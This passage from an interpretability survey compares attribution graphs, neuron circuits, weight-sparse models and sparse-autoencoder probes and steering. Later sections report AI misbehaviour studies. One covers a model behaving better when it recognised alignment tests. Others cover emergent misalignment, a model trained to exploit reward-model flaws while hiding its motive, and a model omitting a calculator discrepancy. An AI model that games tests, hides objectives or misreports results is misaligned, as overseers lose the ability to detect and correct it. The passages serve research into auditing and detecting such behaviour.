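| Links | Estimated effects on a chosen output measure | Exact contributions within the local replacement model |
| Scope | Usually a set of texts that share one behaviour | One prompt |
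| Main costs | Autoencoders for every part of the model, then many passes over the dataset | A transcoder for all layers, then one backward pass per node |
| Left out | How MLPs compute, and whatever contrasting texts have in common | Why heads attend where they do, and inactive latents |

The two methods can find different latents because they treat attention differently. The indirect effects that Marks and colleagues compute include any change a latent causes in the attention patterns, so a refusal latent that works by redirecting attention can score highly, even though the circuit doesn't show how it works. An attribution graph excludes the latent's effect through changes in attention patterns.

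An advantage of the graph is that it can include latents for parts of a task that stay constant across inputs. A latent for "a verb comes next" cancels out when "The teacher" is compared with "The teachers", but it can appear in the graph of either one. The disadvantage is that many nodes are then obvious. For example, the graph for an addition problem includes latents that respond to any mathematical text.

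Results for one prompt are also harder to generalise. Haiku completed twelve prompts with the word "during", but no single latent was active for all twelve, so graphs of the same behaviour can contain different nodes. Grouping latents by hand makes these graphs comparable, but it loses detail and takes a lot of work. Ameisen and colleagues found no automatic method that covered all the groupings they needed. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) later proposed automatic grouping to reduce the work.

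## Circuits built without autoencoders

Sparse feature circuits and attribution graphs both replace a model's neurons with learned latents, because many researchers think single neurons respond to too many unrelated things to be useful nodes. Turner and colleagues still started from this view in August 2026. The agreement experiments seemed to support it, since circuits of neurons needed to be far larger than circuits of latents to perform as well. Researchers later found that this comparison was biased against neurons. By the end of 2026, some were arguing that neurons are readable enough to study directly, and others had trained language models with so few connections that people could trace whole circuits by hand.

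### A fairer comparison for neurons

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), Arora, Wu and colleagues repeated Marks and colleagues' agreement tests on a larger model, Llama 3.1 8B. For each of the four sentence types, they ranked nodes using 300 sentence pairs and tested the resulting circuits on 40 others. The latents came from Llama Scope autoencoders with eight latents per activation dimension. As in the original work, the circuits could also include error terms.

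They changed the neuron baseline in two ways. The first change was where in the MLP layer they measured. If aᵢ is the value of neuron i and wᵢ is its column of the output matrix, the layer's output is

MLP(x) = a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + … + aₙwₙ

Earlier circuit work had used the coordinates of this sum as its "neurons". Arora and colleagues instead used a₁ to aₙ, the values before multiplication by the output matrix.

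Suppose, for example, that an MLP has one active neuron, with value 3 and output vector (0.5, −0.5, 0.5, 0.5), and that a later layer takes the dot product of the MLP output with the same vector. The MLP output is (1.5, −1.5, 1.5, 1.5) and the dot product is 3. A circuit whose nodes are neurons can capture this effect with one node, but a circuit whose nodes are output coordinates needs all four, because each contributes only 0.75. Each MLP in Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 output coordinates, so a single neuron's effect can be spread over thousands of nodes. There is also little reason to expect these coordinates, like those of the residual stream, to mean anything individually.

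Measuring before the output matrix made the circuits about 100 times smaller at the same scores. Latents still did somewhat better than neurons until Arora and colleagues made a second change, ranking the nodes with relevance patching (RelP) instead of integrated gradients. About 200 neurons then reached nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, in a model with roughly 459,000 MLP neurons per token. RelP helped latents much less. It slightly improved circuits from autoencoders on MLP outputs but did not improve circuits from autoencoders on the residual stream.

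The result also held when the search used single sentences instead of contrasting pairs. RelP replaces parts of the model with linear approximations, but Arora and colleagues tested every circuit in the unmodified model. A poor approximation could therefore lead them to choose the wrong neurons, but it could not inflate a circuit's score.

The 200 neurons don't fully explain agreement, though. The circuit leaves out how attention heads carry the subject's number to the verb, because the heads keep working normally when researchers ablate the other neurons. A person can look through 200 neurons, but the connections are much harder to inspect. Starting from the 1,000 highest-ranked neurons, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 edges to reach a faithfulness above 80%, which is too many for anyone to read in a diagram.

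### The Dallas question again

Arora and colleagues also looked for the two-step reasoning that Lindsey and colleagues had found in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They gave Llama 3.1 8B Instruct 50 questions like "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" and kept the neurons that contributed at least 0.5% of the summed logits of the five likeliest answers. For the Dallas question this left 257 neurons, after they had excluded 12 by hand. From these they picked 23 with particularly meaningful automatic descriptions and sorted them into six groups:

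| Group | Neurons | Example of a description |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | 6 | Washington, D.C. |
| State | 6 | Statehood |
| Dallas | 2 | Primarily Houston |
| Texas | 2 | None listed |
| Say a capital | 4 | The phrase "is" when referring to state capitals |
| Say Austin | 3 | Words ending in "un" |

The groups match those in the Haiku graph, but Arora and colleagues knew that graph when they chose less than a tenth of the neurons, and some descriptions fit their group only loosely. Their interventions are better evidence. When they multiplied each group's values by a factor between −4 and 4, the model's top answer changed for every group except "state", in ways that fit the groups' supposed roles. For example, when they suppressed the Texas group, the model named the capital of a different state.

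Arora and colleagues changed the value of a single neuron in the "say a capital" group, and this switched the top answer from the capital to the state, such as from "Austin" to "Texas", on most of the 50 questions. The intermediate step therefore appears in two different models and with two kinds of unit, so the transcoder is unlikely to have created it.

### The 2026 case against superposition

A model can have a good neuron circuit for one task and still use superposition elsewhere. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) makes the much broader claim that researchers misread the main evidence for superposition. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped collect some of that evidence.

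Cammarata's first examples come from InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network. One of its neurons responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and Bricken and colleagues used it in 2023 to introduce polysemantic neurons. Cammarata now thinks the neuron detects a V shape that cats and cars share, according to the news report *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). He and Chris Olah found another well-known circuit in 2019, in which a car detector spreads its signal over several dog neurons. They had assumed that the network stored the car in that combination so that later neurons could recover it. Cammarata has since concluded that no later neuron reads the combination, and he knows of no other published circuit of this type.

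He also retrained the network. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99 to 100% were after he made ordinary improvements to the architecture, keeping the model's size and training data the same. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Superposition predicts that a smaller network will pack more unrelated things into each neuron, but in his networks the neurons became more general as the networks shrank. For example, a small network might have one neuron for all cars, while a larger one had separate neurons for many kinds of car. The test is useful because the two explanations predict different results, though image classifiers may be a poor guide to language models.

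For language models, the main evidence is a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B. Qwen models, like Llama models, use gated neurons, whose value is

a = SiLU(g) × u

where g and u are two different dot products with the MLP's input. SiLU hardly changes large positive numbers and turns large negative ones into almost zero. With g = 4 and u = 2 the neuron's value is about 7.9, and with g = 4 and u = −2 it is about −7.9, so the same neuron can push the residual stream in two opposite directions. Cammarata calls these two signs the neuron's poles and judges them separately. He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. In 2023, by contrast, an automated project he had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

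These percentages depend heavily on definitions, as Cammarata acknowledges. A neuron with two unrelated jobs, one on each sign, counts as two poles with one job each. The share with a single job also falls when the audit includes weaker activations. One neuron responds to the Titanic when strongly active, but also to other voyages and steam engines when weakly active. He explains most such mixtures as "recursive generalization", in which a neuron develops new uses from old ones during training. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" later detected "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". This history explains how the uses are related, but they might still be hard to predict from the final neuron alone.

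### Measurements from Goodfire and Anthropic

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, November 2026) presents Goodfire's more technical evidence, from a mixture-of-experts model called Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Each layer of such a model contains many small MLPs, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. When Tigges and colleagues set the weakest 92.2% of the chosen experts' neurons to zero on every token, the model's prediction loss rose by 2.9%. They conclude that neurons matter mainly at their extreme values, which are also the easiest to describe.

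They then traced what activates each neuron and how later neurons use its output, and grouped these patterns into modes. Most neurons had a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect. AI agents wrote a description of each neuron, which Tigges and colleagues tested in three ways:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Tell passages that activate the neuron from random text | 95% accuracy |
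| Replace an ablated neuron with values predicted from the description | Repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired |
| Write text that activates the neuron | Higher values than any in a collection of 10 billion tokens |

A description that is too broad can easily pass the first test, because random text rarely contains the cases it wrongly covers. The second test is harder to pass, because a description that predicts high values in the wrong places would do damage of its own. But the second test covered only high activations, so we learn little from it about the weaker ones that Cammarata found harder to classify.

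*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic's Fellows Program, examines what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct is active when a prompt is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when a prompt asks who wrote the fourth Gospel. The neuron looks polysemantic from its inputs, and its automatic description doesn't mention the name John, but it adds "John" to the output in both cases.

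A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This is narrower than finding that 99% of neurons have a single meaning, since the John neuron passes the test even though a hacking tool and an evangelist have little in common. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. Facts were more spread out, and making the model get one wrong usually required changing many neurons, although most of these represented something related to the fact.

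Goodfire sells interpretability products, so it has a commercial interest in the claim that models are easy to understand. Anthropic backs Goodfire, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* (November 2026), so the Fellows study is not entirely independent either. But Anthropic has invested years of research in autoencoders and transcoders, which gives it a reason to be sceptical of neurons.

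### Objections and a test on 23 models

The same news report quotes two sharp reactions to Cammarata's essay. Chris Potts of Stanford University considered it little more than a hunch, and the Alignment Research Center's Jacob Hilton put the share of the best models' workings that anyone understands at under 0.01%. Hilton's objection is compatible with most of Cammarata's evidence, because someone could know what every neuron in a model responds to and still not know how hundreds of thousands of them produce an answer together.

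A group posting as inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, put numbers on this problem. They allowed the loss to rise by the same 2.9% as in Goodfire's experiment and measured how many neurons 23 open models had to keep on each token. In the four families of dense models, which have no experts, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, for example, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the larger models have so many more neurons that the number needed still rose:

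| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

These numbers are consistent with the 200 neurons in the agreement circuit, because that circuit only has to select between two forms of a verb, while the models in the table have to predict ordinary text almost as well as before. The counts don't show whether each neuron has a single function, since a larger model could store more knowledge and use more specialised neurons. The group has announced a separate study to check Cammarata's 90%.

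They criticize Goodfire's own figure more directly. In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, every token also passes through a shared expert, which Tigges and colleagues had left untouched. Counting that expert raises the share of active neurons kept from 7.8% to about 18%. The router may also make neurons look more selective than they are, because each expert receives only certain tokens. In two other mixture-of-experts models, sorting the tokens into groups with an ordinary clustering algorithm had almost the same effect. The group has not yet run this check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token's identity.

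Older image models give more mixed evidence. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compares neurons with principal components in AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, and finds that the components give more complete and interpretable explanations. Cammarata could reply that later architectures, such as InceptionV1, fixed problems that early ones had. If he is right, neurons are more readable in some architectures than in others, and researchers would have to check each new type of model.

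### What neurons leave out

Neurons describe only what the MLP layers compute. They do not cover attention outputs or directly show what the residual stream contains at a given point. Llama 3.1 8B has about 112 neurons for every dimension of its residual stream, so their output vectors cannot all be at right angles, and a later layer reads a sum in which many of them overlap. In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons. She argues that the stream needs compression much more than the neurons do, and that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference.

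If Linsefors is right, neurons would be natural nodes for what an MLP computes, while autoencoders would still be useful for separating what has accumulated in the residual stream. Explanations of attention depend on that separation, including the account of how a refusal latent stopped Haiku from picking the right option. Shone and Dunlap's finding that outputs keep their meaning across layers suggests another way to describe the stream, by listing the neurons that wrote to it. That list would be long, and it would omit whatever the attention layers had brought in from other tokens.

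The comparison with latents may also depend on the autoencoders. Llama Scope may have been a weak baseline, since its latents had less effect than those of Gemma Scope in the ablation tests of Cho and colleagues. But Arora and colleagues repeated their experiment on Gemma 2 2B and 9B with Gemma Scope and reached the same conclusion. They did not include transcoders in the agreement tests, although transcoders are the closest alternative, since they also describe what an MLP computes. Ameisen and colleagues had not built their attribution graphs from neurons with the same tracing method. Nobody has therefore shown how much transcoders add to a neuron graph.

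Neurons have practical advantages over autoencoder features even where the two work equally well. They are part of the model, so there is no dictionary to train and no unlabelled error term. They also make it easy to compare two versions of a model. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) matched each neuron of a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original, which helped an auditor find behaviours that the fine-tuning had added. With autoencoders, researchers would first have to check that a dictionary trained on one version still fits the other. The main drawback of neurons is their number. Arora and colleagues say that a reasonably complete circuit has too many for a person to interpret, so they later built ADAG to group and describe them.

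### Training models with mostly zero weights

The circuits are large partly because nearly every neuron in an ordinary model connects to everything in the residual stream. Leo Gao, who had led the TopK work, and other OpenAI researchers removed most of those connections during training. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025), they trained small transformers on Python code and let only a fixed share of the weights be nonzero, about one in 1,000 in the sparsest models.

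Their procedure resembles TopK, applied to weights instead of latents. After each training step, they keep the entries with the largest absolute values in every weight matrix and set the rest to zero. They keep all the weights at first, then gradually keep fewer. Unlike a latent outside the top k, a weight set to zero still receives a gradient, so it can return if the next update makes it large enough.

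To measure the effect, they wrote 20 tasks with two possible next tokens, such as choosing whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of nodes that kept the average loss at 0.15 (a probability of about 86% for the right token) when all other nodes were fixed at their average values. The circuits in a sparse model had about one sixteenth as many edges as those in an ordinary model that predicted Python equally well. Each of these edges is a single weight, whereas an edge between two latents can summarise thousands of weights.

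The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. In the first MLP layer, one neuron is positive on any opening quotation mark, and another is positive on a double mark and negative on a single one. An attention head in layer 10 uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string. A positive value then produces a double closing mark, and a negative value produces a single one. Gao and colleagues spent about a day on each of the three circuits they interpreted by hand.

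A second circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all previous tokens and compares the result with a threshold. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the threshold is 0.15. A nested list with two open brackets in ten tokens gives 0.2, and a flat list with one gives 0.1, so the model closes both correctly. But two open brackets in 40 tokens give only 0.05, so the model should treat the nested list as flat. Gao and colleagues found this error on long lists, even in the complete model. They also caused the opposite error by adding stray brackets in a comment before a flat list. Ordinary models of similar ability also made the error on long lists. Few circuits in this field have led researchers to a mistake that nobody had been looking for, so this is unusually strong evidence for the explanation.

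Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of similar ability. At a fixed size, setting more weights to zero made the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Widening the models while keeping the same number of nonzero weights made the circuits smaller and the predictions better, but Gao and colleagues could not keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They do not expect the method ever to produce a model that competes with the best ones. Even at this size, harder tasks gave less tidy circuits. The components shown in the simplified diagram of the bracket circuit have 283 connections to the rest of the network. The diagram omits 59 other components, whose connections are not included in that count.

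To apply the method to existing models, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two at every layer. Each bridge's encoder applies a linear map and keeps only the entries with the largest absolute values, so the bridge is a sparse autoencoder whose latents are the sparse model's activations. When they changed the quotation-mark signal in the sparse model and carried the change across a bridge, the ordinary model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. A similar edit, meant to make a model put a colon after "return True", had a weaker effect.

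## Practical uses and comparisons with simpler methods

Researchers have mostly judged latents and circuits by how well they describe a language model. In 2025 several groups asked whether latents help with tasks that people already want done, such as detecting harmful requests or changing how a model writes. Simpler methods exist for most of these tasks, so a sparse autoencoder is worth training only if it beats them. The result depends heavily on whether the researcher knows in advance what to look for.

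### Detecting a known concept

The usual detector is a linear probe on the model's activations. An ordinary probe uses the whole activation x, while an SAE probe uses only a few latents, for example 16:

ordinary probe: p = σ(w·x + b)

SAE probe: p = σ(w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₆z₁₆ + b)

The autoencoder computes its latents from the activation x, so they cannot contain any information about the text that x lacks. An SAE probe could still do better than an ordinary probe on x when training examples are few or faulty. An activation in Gemma 2 9B has 3,584 numbers, and an ordinary probe fits a weight to each, so some weights will reflect chance patterns or errors in the training data. A probe on sixteen meaningful latents is less likely to pick these up because it fits only sixteen weights.

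In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) looked for this advantage on 113 classification datasets. They also tested four conditions that should favour SAE probes: few training examples, very unequal classes, wrong labels, and test texts that differ from the training texts. With so many datasets, any reasonable method will win on some by luck, so they simulated a practitioner who picks whichever ordinary method, such as logistic regression or nearest neighbours, does best on validation data. Adding SAE probes to the practitioner's options brought no consistent improvement.

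Kantamneni and colleagues got similar results with ordinary methods and SAE probes when exposing faults in the datasets, such as wrong labels or accidental cues. SAE probes had at first seemed better at this because a person can read descriptions of the latents a probe relies on.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind tested a task closer to real use, detecting harmful intent in users' requests. In *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks*, they trained probes on one set of requests and tested them on different kinds, including jailbreaks, which disguise a harmful request to get past a model's safety training. Ordinary probes were nearly perfect even on the unfamiliar requests. A probe using a single autoencoder latent could not fit the training data. Probes using about 20 latents could, but they did distinctly worse than ordinary probes on the unfamiliar requests.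 Training the autoencoder on chat data closed about half of this gap.

In one of their controls, a probe that read the whole reconstruction x̂, instead of a few latents, also did worse on unfamiliar requests than a probe on x. Choosing the wrong latents cannot explain this, so some of the information about harmful intent must have been in the error term, which probes on the latents or x̂ cannot read. Absorption may add to the problem.

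Google DeepMind researchers had predicted that an interpretable classifier would be more robust on new kinds of text, but *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) reports that this turned out to be mostly false. It mentions one counterexample, in which Nguyen and colleagues found that SAE probes were better at detecting personal information such as names and addresses, although the SAE probe did worse when all the data were in English.

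### Steering

To steer a model, researchers add a direction to its activations while it writes:

x′ = x + αv

The number α sets the strength. With an autoencoder, v is the decoder direction of a latent whose label matches the desired concept. The simplest alternative, difference in means, needs only a set of texts with the concept and a set without it. It sets v to the average activation on the first set minus the average on the second.

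*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared these methods on Gemma 2 2B and 9B. It took its concepts from the labels of *Gemma Scope* latents, so every concept had a latent that was supposed to match it. A language model gave each steered answer three separate scores of 0, 1 or 2, for containing the concept, following the user's instruction and reading fluently. The final score is their harmonic mean, so scores of 2, 1 and 1 give 3/(1/2 + 1 + 1) = 1.2. If any of the three is 0, the final score is 0, so an answer that ignores the instruction gets 0 even if it mentions the concept constantly.

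| Method | Average steering score |
|---|---|
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 0.89 |
| ReFT-r1 (a direction trained on examples of the concept) | 0.54 |
| Difference in means | 0.24 |
| SAE latent | 0.17 |

Latents also did poorly at detecting the same concepts. Their average area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.70, compared with 0.94 for difference in means. Wu and colleagues then used labelled examples to choose the best latent for each concept, instead of relying on the published label. This raised the detection score to about 0.9 but did not improve steering.

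That result suggests that a latent can detect a concept well but have little influence on whether the model writes about it. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) followed this up in *SAEs Are Good for Steering – If You Select the Right Features*. They gave each latent an input score for how well its label describes the texts that activate it, and an output score for how well the label describes the tokens that the latent promotes. Few latents scored highly on both. Discarding latents with low output scores improved steering by a factor of two to three, which made latents competitive with directions trained on labelled examples. Even a threefold gain would leave the *AxBench* score at about 0.5, far below prompting. In May 2026 Anthropic published a preliminary note on finding good steering latents through their connections to later parts of the model.

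Prompting does not solve every steering problem, however. Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in 0% of Anthropic's pre-release alignment tests, largely because it had become good at recognising tests. Telling a model that it isn't being tested may only make it more suspicious. Anthropic's researchers instead subtracted a direction for evaluation awareness from the model's activations, and the rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8%. Google DeepMind notes that the best direction came from simply contrasting prompts, not from an autoencoder. The direction might also have contained something related to misbehaviour itself, which would inflate the 8%, though Google DeepMind doubts this.

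### Latents for reasoning

Detection and steering experiments at least start from concepts that people can define, such as "this request is harmful". Several studies make the more ambitious claim that some latents represent reasoning. They typically compare texts in which a model works through a problem with texts in which it doesn't, and select the latents whose activations differ most. But the two kinds of text also differ in wording, so a latent for the word "wait", which models often write when they reconsider a step, would stand out too.

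*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) first gives a simplified argument for why autoencoders might favour cue words such as "wait". An L1 penalty with λ = 0.5 lowers each latent's value by 0.25 and sets anything weaker than that to zero. Suppose a reasoning text contains such a cue, which has strength 1 and always points in the same direction. The cue keeps a value of 0.75. The rest of the text also has a total strength of about 1, but it varies from text to text and is spread over 100 perpendicular directions. Its typical strength in each direction is only 0.1, so nearly all of it is set to zero. According to the paper's theorem, at most 1.4% of its squared length survives on average. The paper proves a similar result for TopK.

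This argument assumes that reasoning has no stable direction of its own. If it had one, an autoencoder could keep that direction as easily as the one for the word "wait". Because the theorem depends on this assumption, the experiments matter more.

Ma and colleagues tested 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, mostly with Gemma models and *Gemma Scope* or *Gemma Scope 2* autoencoders. For each combination, they selected the 100 latents whose activations differed most between reasoning texts and ordinary web text. They then added to the ordinary text a few of the words that most strongly activated each latent. This significantly raised the activations of 45 to 90% of the latents, depending on the combination, although the added words contributed no reasoning.

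The range of 45 to 90% includes weak effects. In the 14 combinations with the three main models, 23 to 66% of latents showed a large effect. Ma and colleagues also tried several ways of inserting words and counted only the strongest result for each latent, which makes an effect easier to find.

Gemini 3 Pro searched for counterexamples for the latents that did not respond to inserted words. It guessed what pattern each latent detected, wrote texts that contained the pattern but no reasoning, and paraphrased reasoning texts to remove the pattern but keep the argument. A text without reasoning counted against the latent if it activated the latent at more than half its maximum on the original reasoning texts. A paraphrase counted against it if the activation fell below 5% of that maximum. Gemini had up to ten rounds to find three of each. None of the 248 latents tested qualified as a reasoning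 latent. Many responded to phrases such as "Let's break down" or "We are given".

This is a demanding standard. Even the Arabic latent that Bricken and colleagues chose as a clear example was inactive on some Arabic text, so it would help to know how latents with well-established labels perform on the same test. The result also concerns single latents, and Ma and colleagues do not rule out that reasoning is spread over many latents, or that some latents combine a verbal cue with part of the reasoning.

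They also steered Gemma 3 12B with the three highest-ranked latents and measured its accuracy on competition mathematics (AIME) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA):

| | AIME | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 26.7% | 37.9% |
| Latent 1053 | 20.0% | 13.6% |
| Latent 0 | 10.0% | 20.2% |
| Latent 578 | 26.7% | 33.3% |

The paper's abstract describes these changes as minimal, but steering with two of the latents lowered scores considerably. GPQA questions have four options, so guessing would give 25%. Scores below that suggest that strong steering often kept the model from giving a usable answer, which is weak evidence about whether the latents represent reasoning. The word insertions and counterexamples are much better evidence that they do not.

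### Discovering unknown concepts

In all the comparisons so far, the researchers knew the concept beforehand and could collect examples of it. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts* that this explains the poor results. Someone with labelled examples can fit a direction to exactly the concept they want, whereas an autoencoder's training doesn't target any particular concept. Someone who doesn't know what to look for has no examples to label, but can search the thousands of candidate concepts in an autoencoder's dictionary.

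In OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on narrow sets of bad answers, such as incorrect health advice. The model then gave harmful answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. They ran the same prompts through the model before and after fine-tuning and ranked the sparse autoencoder latents by how much their activity had increased. They then steered the model with the top-ranked latents.

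In ordinary text, the latent with the strongest effect was active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding its direction to the original GPT-4o produced harmful answers, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models reduced them. The latent's activity also separated misaligned models from normal ones. These results support the hypothesis that fine-tuning had strengthened a "toxic persona" the model had already learned from its training text.

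Parts of this result can be obtained without an autoencoder. In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) found a direction with similar effects by subtracting average activations, and used it to reduce misbehaviour in other fine-tuned models. However, that direction has no label. The autoencoder's main contribution was the idea of a persona, which researchers could reach by looking up where else the latent was active.

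Google DeepMind gives another example, latents that indicate whether a language model knows facts about a person or thing. Researchers found them without looking for anything related to refusal, yet steering with them changed how often the model said it didn't know. The latents in Claude 3.5 Haiku that suppress "can't answer" for well-known people seem to do the same thing.

Latents can also help people study texts instead of models. Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, train an autoencoder on text embeddings and select the latents that best predict an outcome, such as whether readers click on a headline. A language model then labels those latents. On real datasets, this method produced about twice as many statistically significant findings as earlier methods that have language models propose hypotheses directly, and it used a tenth or less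 of the computation. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, compared the answers of ten chatbots and found that Grok 4 asked for clarification of ambiguous requests, or resolved the ambiguity itself, more often than the others.

For this use, a latent only has to describe the texts, whether or not the language model relies on it, and researchers can check its label against the texts. Many objections to autoencoders, including those about causal effects and missing features, are therefore less serious here. Peng and Movva helped develop one of these methods, so they have a reason to favor this argument, but the comparisons with language models are direct evidence for it.

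The best-known test of discovery in a language model is an auditing game. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to exploit flaws in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. They first gave it invented documents about 52 such flaws, such as a supposed preference for recipes with chocolate. Further training taught it to act on most of them and to hide its motive. Four teams that did not know the objective then investigated the model. The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data found the objective, some with the help of an autoencoder. The fourth team, which could only chat with the model, did not find it.

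Google DeepMind notes that this success is less impressive than it looks. The autoencoder's training data contained the invented documents, so some teams were in effect using the autoencoder to search for suspicious text. A later Anthropic experiment supports this objection, since automated auditors succeeded with an autoencoder trained on data that included the invented documents and failed with one trained on data without them.

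Peng and colleagues' distinction still fits most of the evidence, including the SHIFT experiment, in which a person discovered the gender cue by reading latents and then removed it. But ordinary probes also exposed the faults in Kantamneni and colleagues' datasets, so autoencoders aren't always necessary for discovery. An autoencoder also cannot reveal a concept it has no latent for, and a researcher who doesn't know to look for that concept won't notice that it is missing.

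### Describing activations in words

An autoencoder can only describe an activation with the latents in its dictionary. Anthropic's natural language autoencoder replaces the dictionary with ordinary text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, build it from two copies of the language model they want to study. The first copy, the verbalizer V, receives an activation h in place of one word in its prompt and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The second copy, the reconstructor R, sees only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training minimises

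loss = ‖h − R(V(h))‖²

This is the reconstruction error of an ordinary sparse autoencoder, with text in place of the list of latents. The reconstructor learns by gradient descent, but the verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning because a gradient cannot pass through a choice of words. The verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes those that lead to better reconstructions more likely.

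This loss does not require the text to make sense to a person. In early experiments, some verbalizers produced garbled text even as the reconstructions improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues prevented this by first training both copies on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. The copies explained about 30 to 40% of the variance after this step and 60 to 80% by the end of training. To check for a hidden code, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions or translated them into French before reconstruction. The explained variance fell only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

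The descriptions helped explain why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. They mentioned Russian long before the model began its answer. In one case, the word "vodka" seemed to be the only clue, but descriptions mentioned Russian before that word appeared, and the model still answered in Russian when researchers changed it to "champagne". This suggested that the model was guessing the user's native language. The researchers then found training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but not the answer.

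These descriptions usually get the theme right, but they also contain many invented details. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the text did not mention. Claims that recur at several nearby tokens are more often true, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading for repeated themes. Readers can check claims about the text against the original, but they cannot check claims about the model's reasoning this way. The verbalizer is itself a language model and might infer things that the activation does not contain. A latent's label can also be wrong, but the latent's value comes from a single dot product and a simple nonlinear function, which leaves much less room for invention.

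Circuits can therefore help check the descriptions. In another test, Opus 4.6 used a calculator that researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before it called the calculator. An attribution graph supported this. Latents for "ends in 91" were active on the original problem and outweighed an "ends in 92" latent on the calculator's result.

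Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also compared the two kinds of autoencoder directly, on the model from the auditing game. An automated auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.6, investigated the model with different sets of tools. The auditor succeeded if it established that the model knew it was exploiting documented flaws in reward models. Neither autoencoder was trained on the invented documents.

With natural language autoencoders, auditors could find this root cause even without access to the training data. Ordinary sparse autoencoders did not reliably help, whichever set of tools the auditors had. Finding the root cause was a discovery task in Peng and colleagues' terms, and the sparse autoencoder failed because its dictionary had latents for individual habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connected them.

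The comparison is limited because the two methods differ in more than their use of text. The verbalizer starts as a copy of the audited model, so its weights already contain what that model learned from the invented documents, whereas the sparse autoencoder learned only from activations on general text. An auditor would have the same advantage with a real model. The choice of layer also mattered. A natural language autoencoder trained two thirds of the way through the model mentioned particular habits but not reward models. When auditors could search only the early training data, which contained the invented documents, searching worked well and natural language autoencoders added nothing.

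The method also takes a lot of compute. For Gemma 3 27B, the reinforcement learning took a day and a half on 16 H100 processors. Describing each activation then takes about 500 tokens, so it is impractical to describe every token in a text longer than about 10,000 tokens. Sparse autoencoders and probes need far less compute to run on every token.

### What the laboratories do now

The negative results led Google DeepMind's interpretability team to give sparse autoencoders a lower priority in March 2025. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team also gave up complete reverse-engineering of neural networks as its main goal. It said that progress towards that goal had been disappointing and that reconstruction errors showed no sign of disappearing. It added that existing methods struggled with the behaviours that now matter most, which involve large models, long written reasoning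 and many actions in a row, and that models had begun to show behaviour worth investigating directly, such as recognising when they were being tested.

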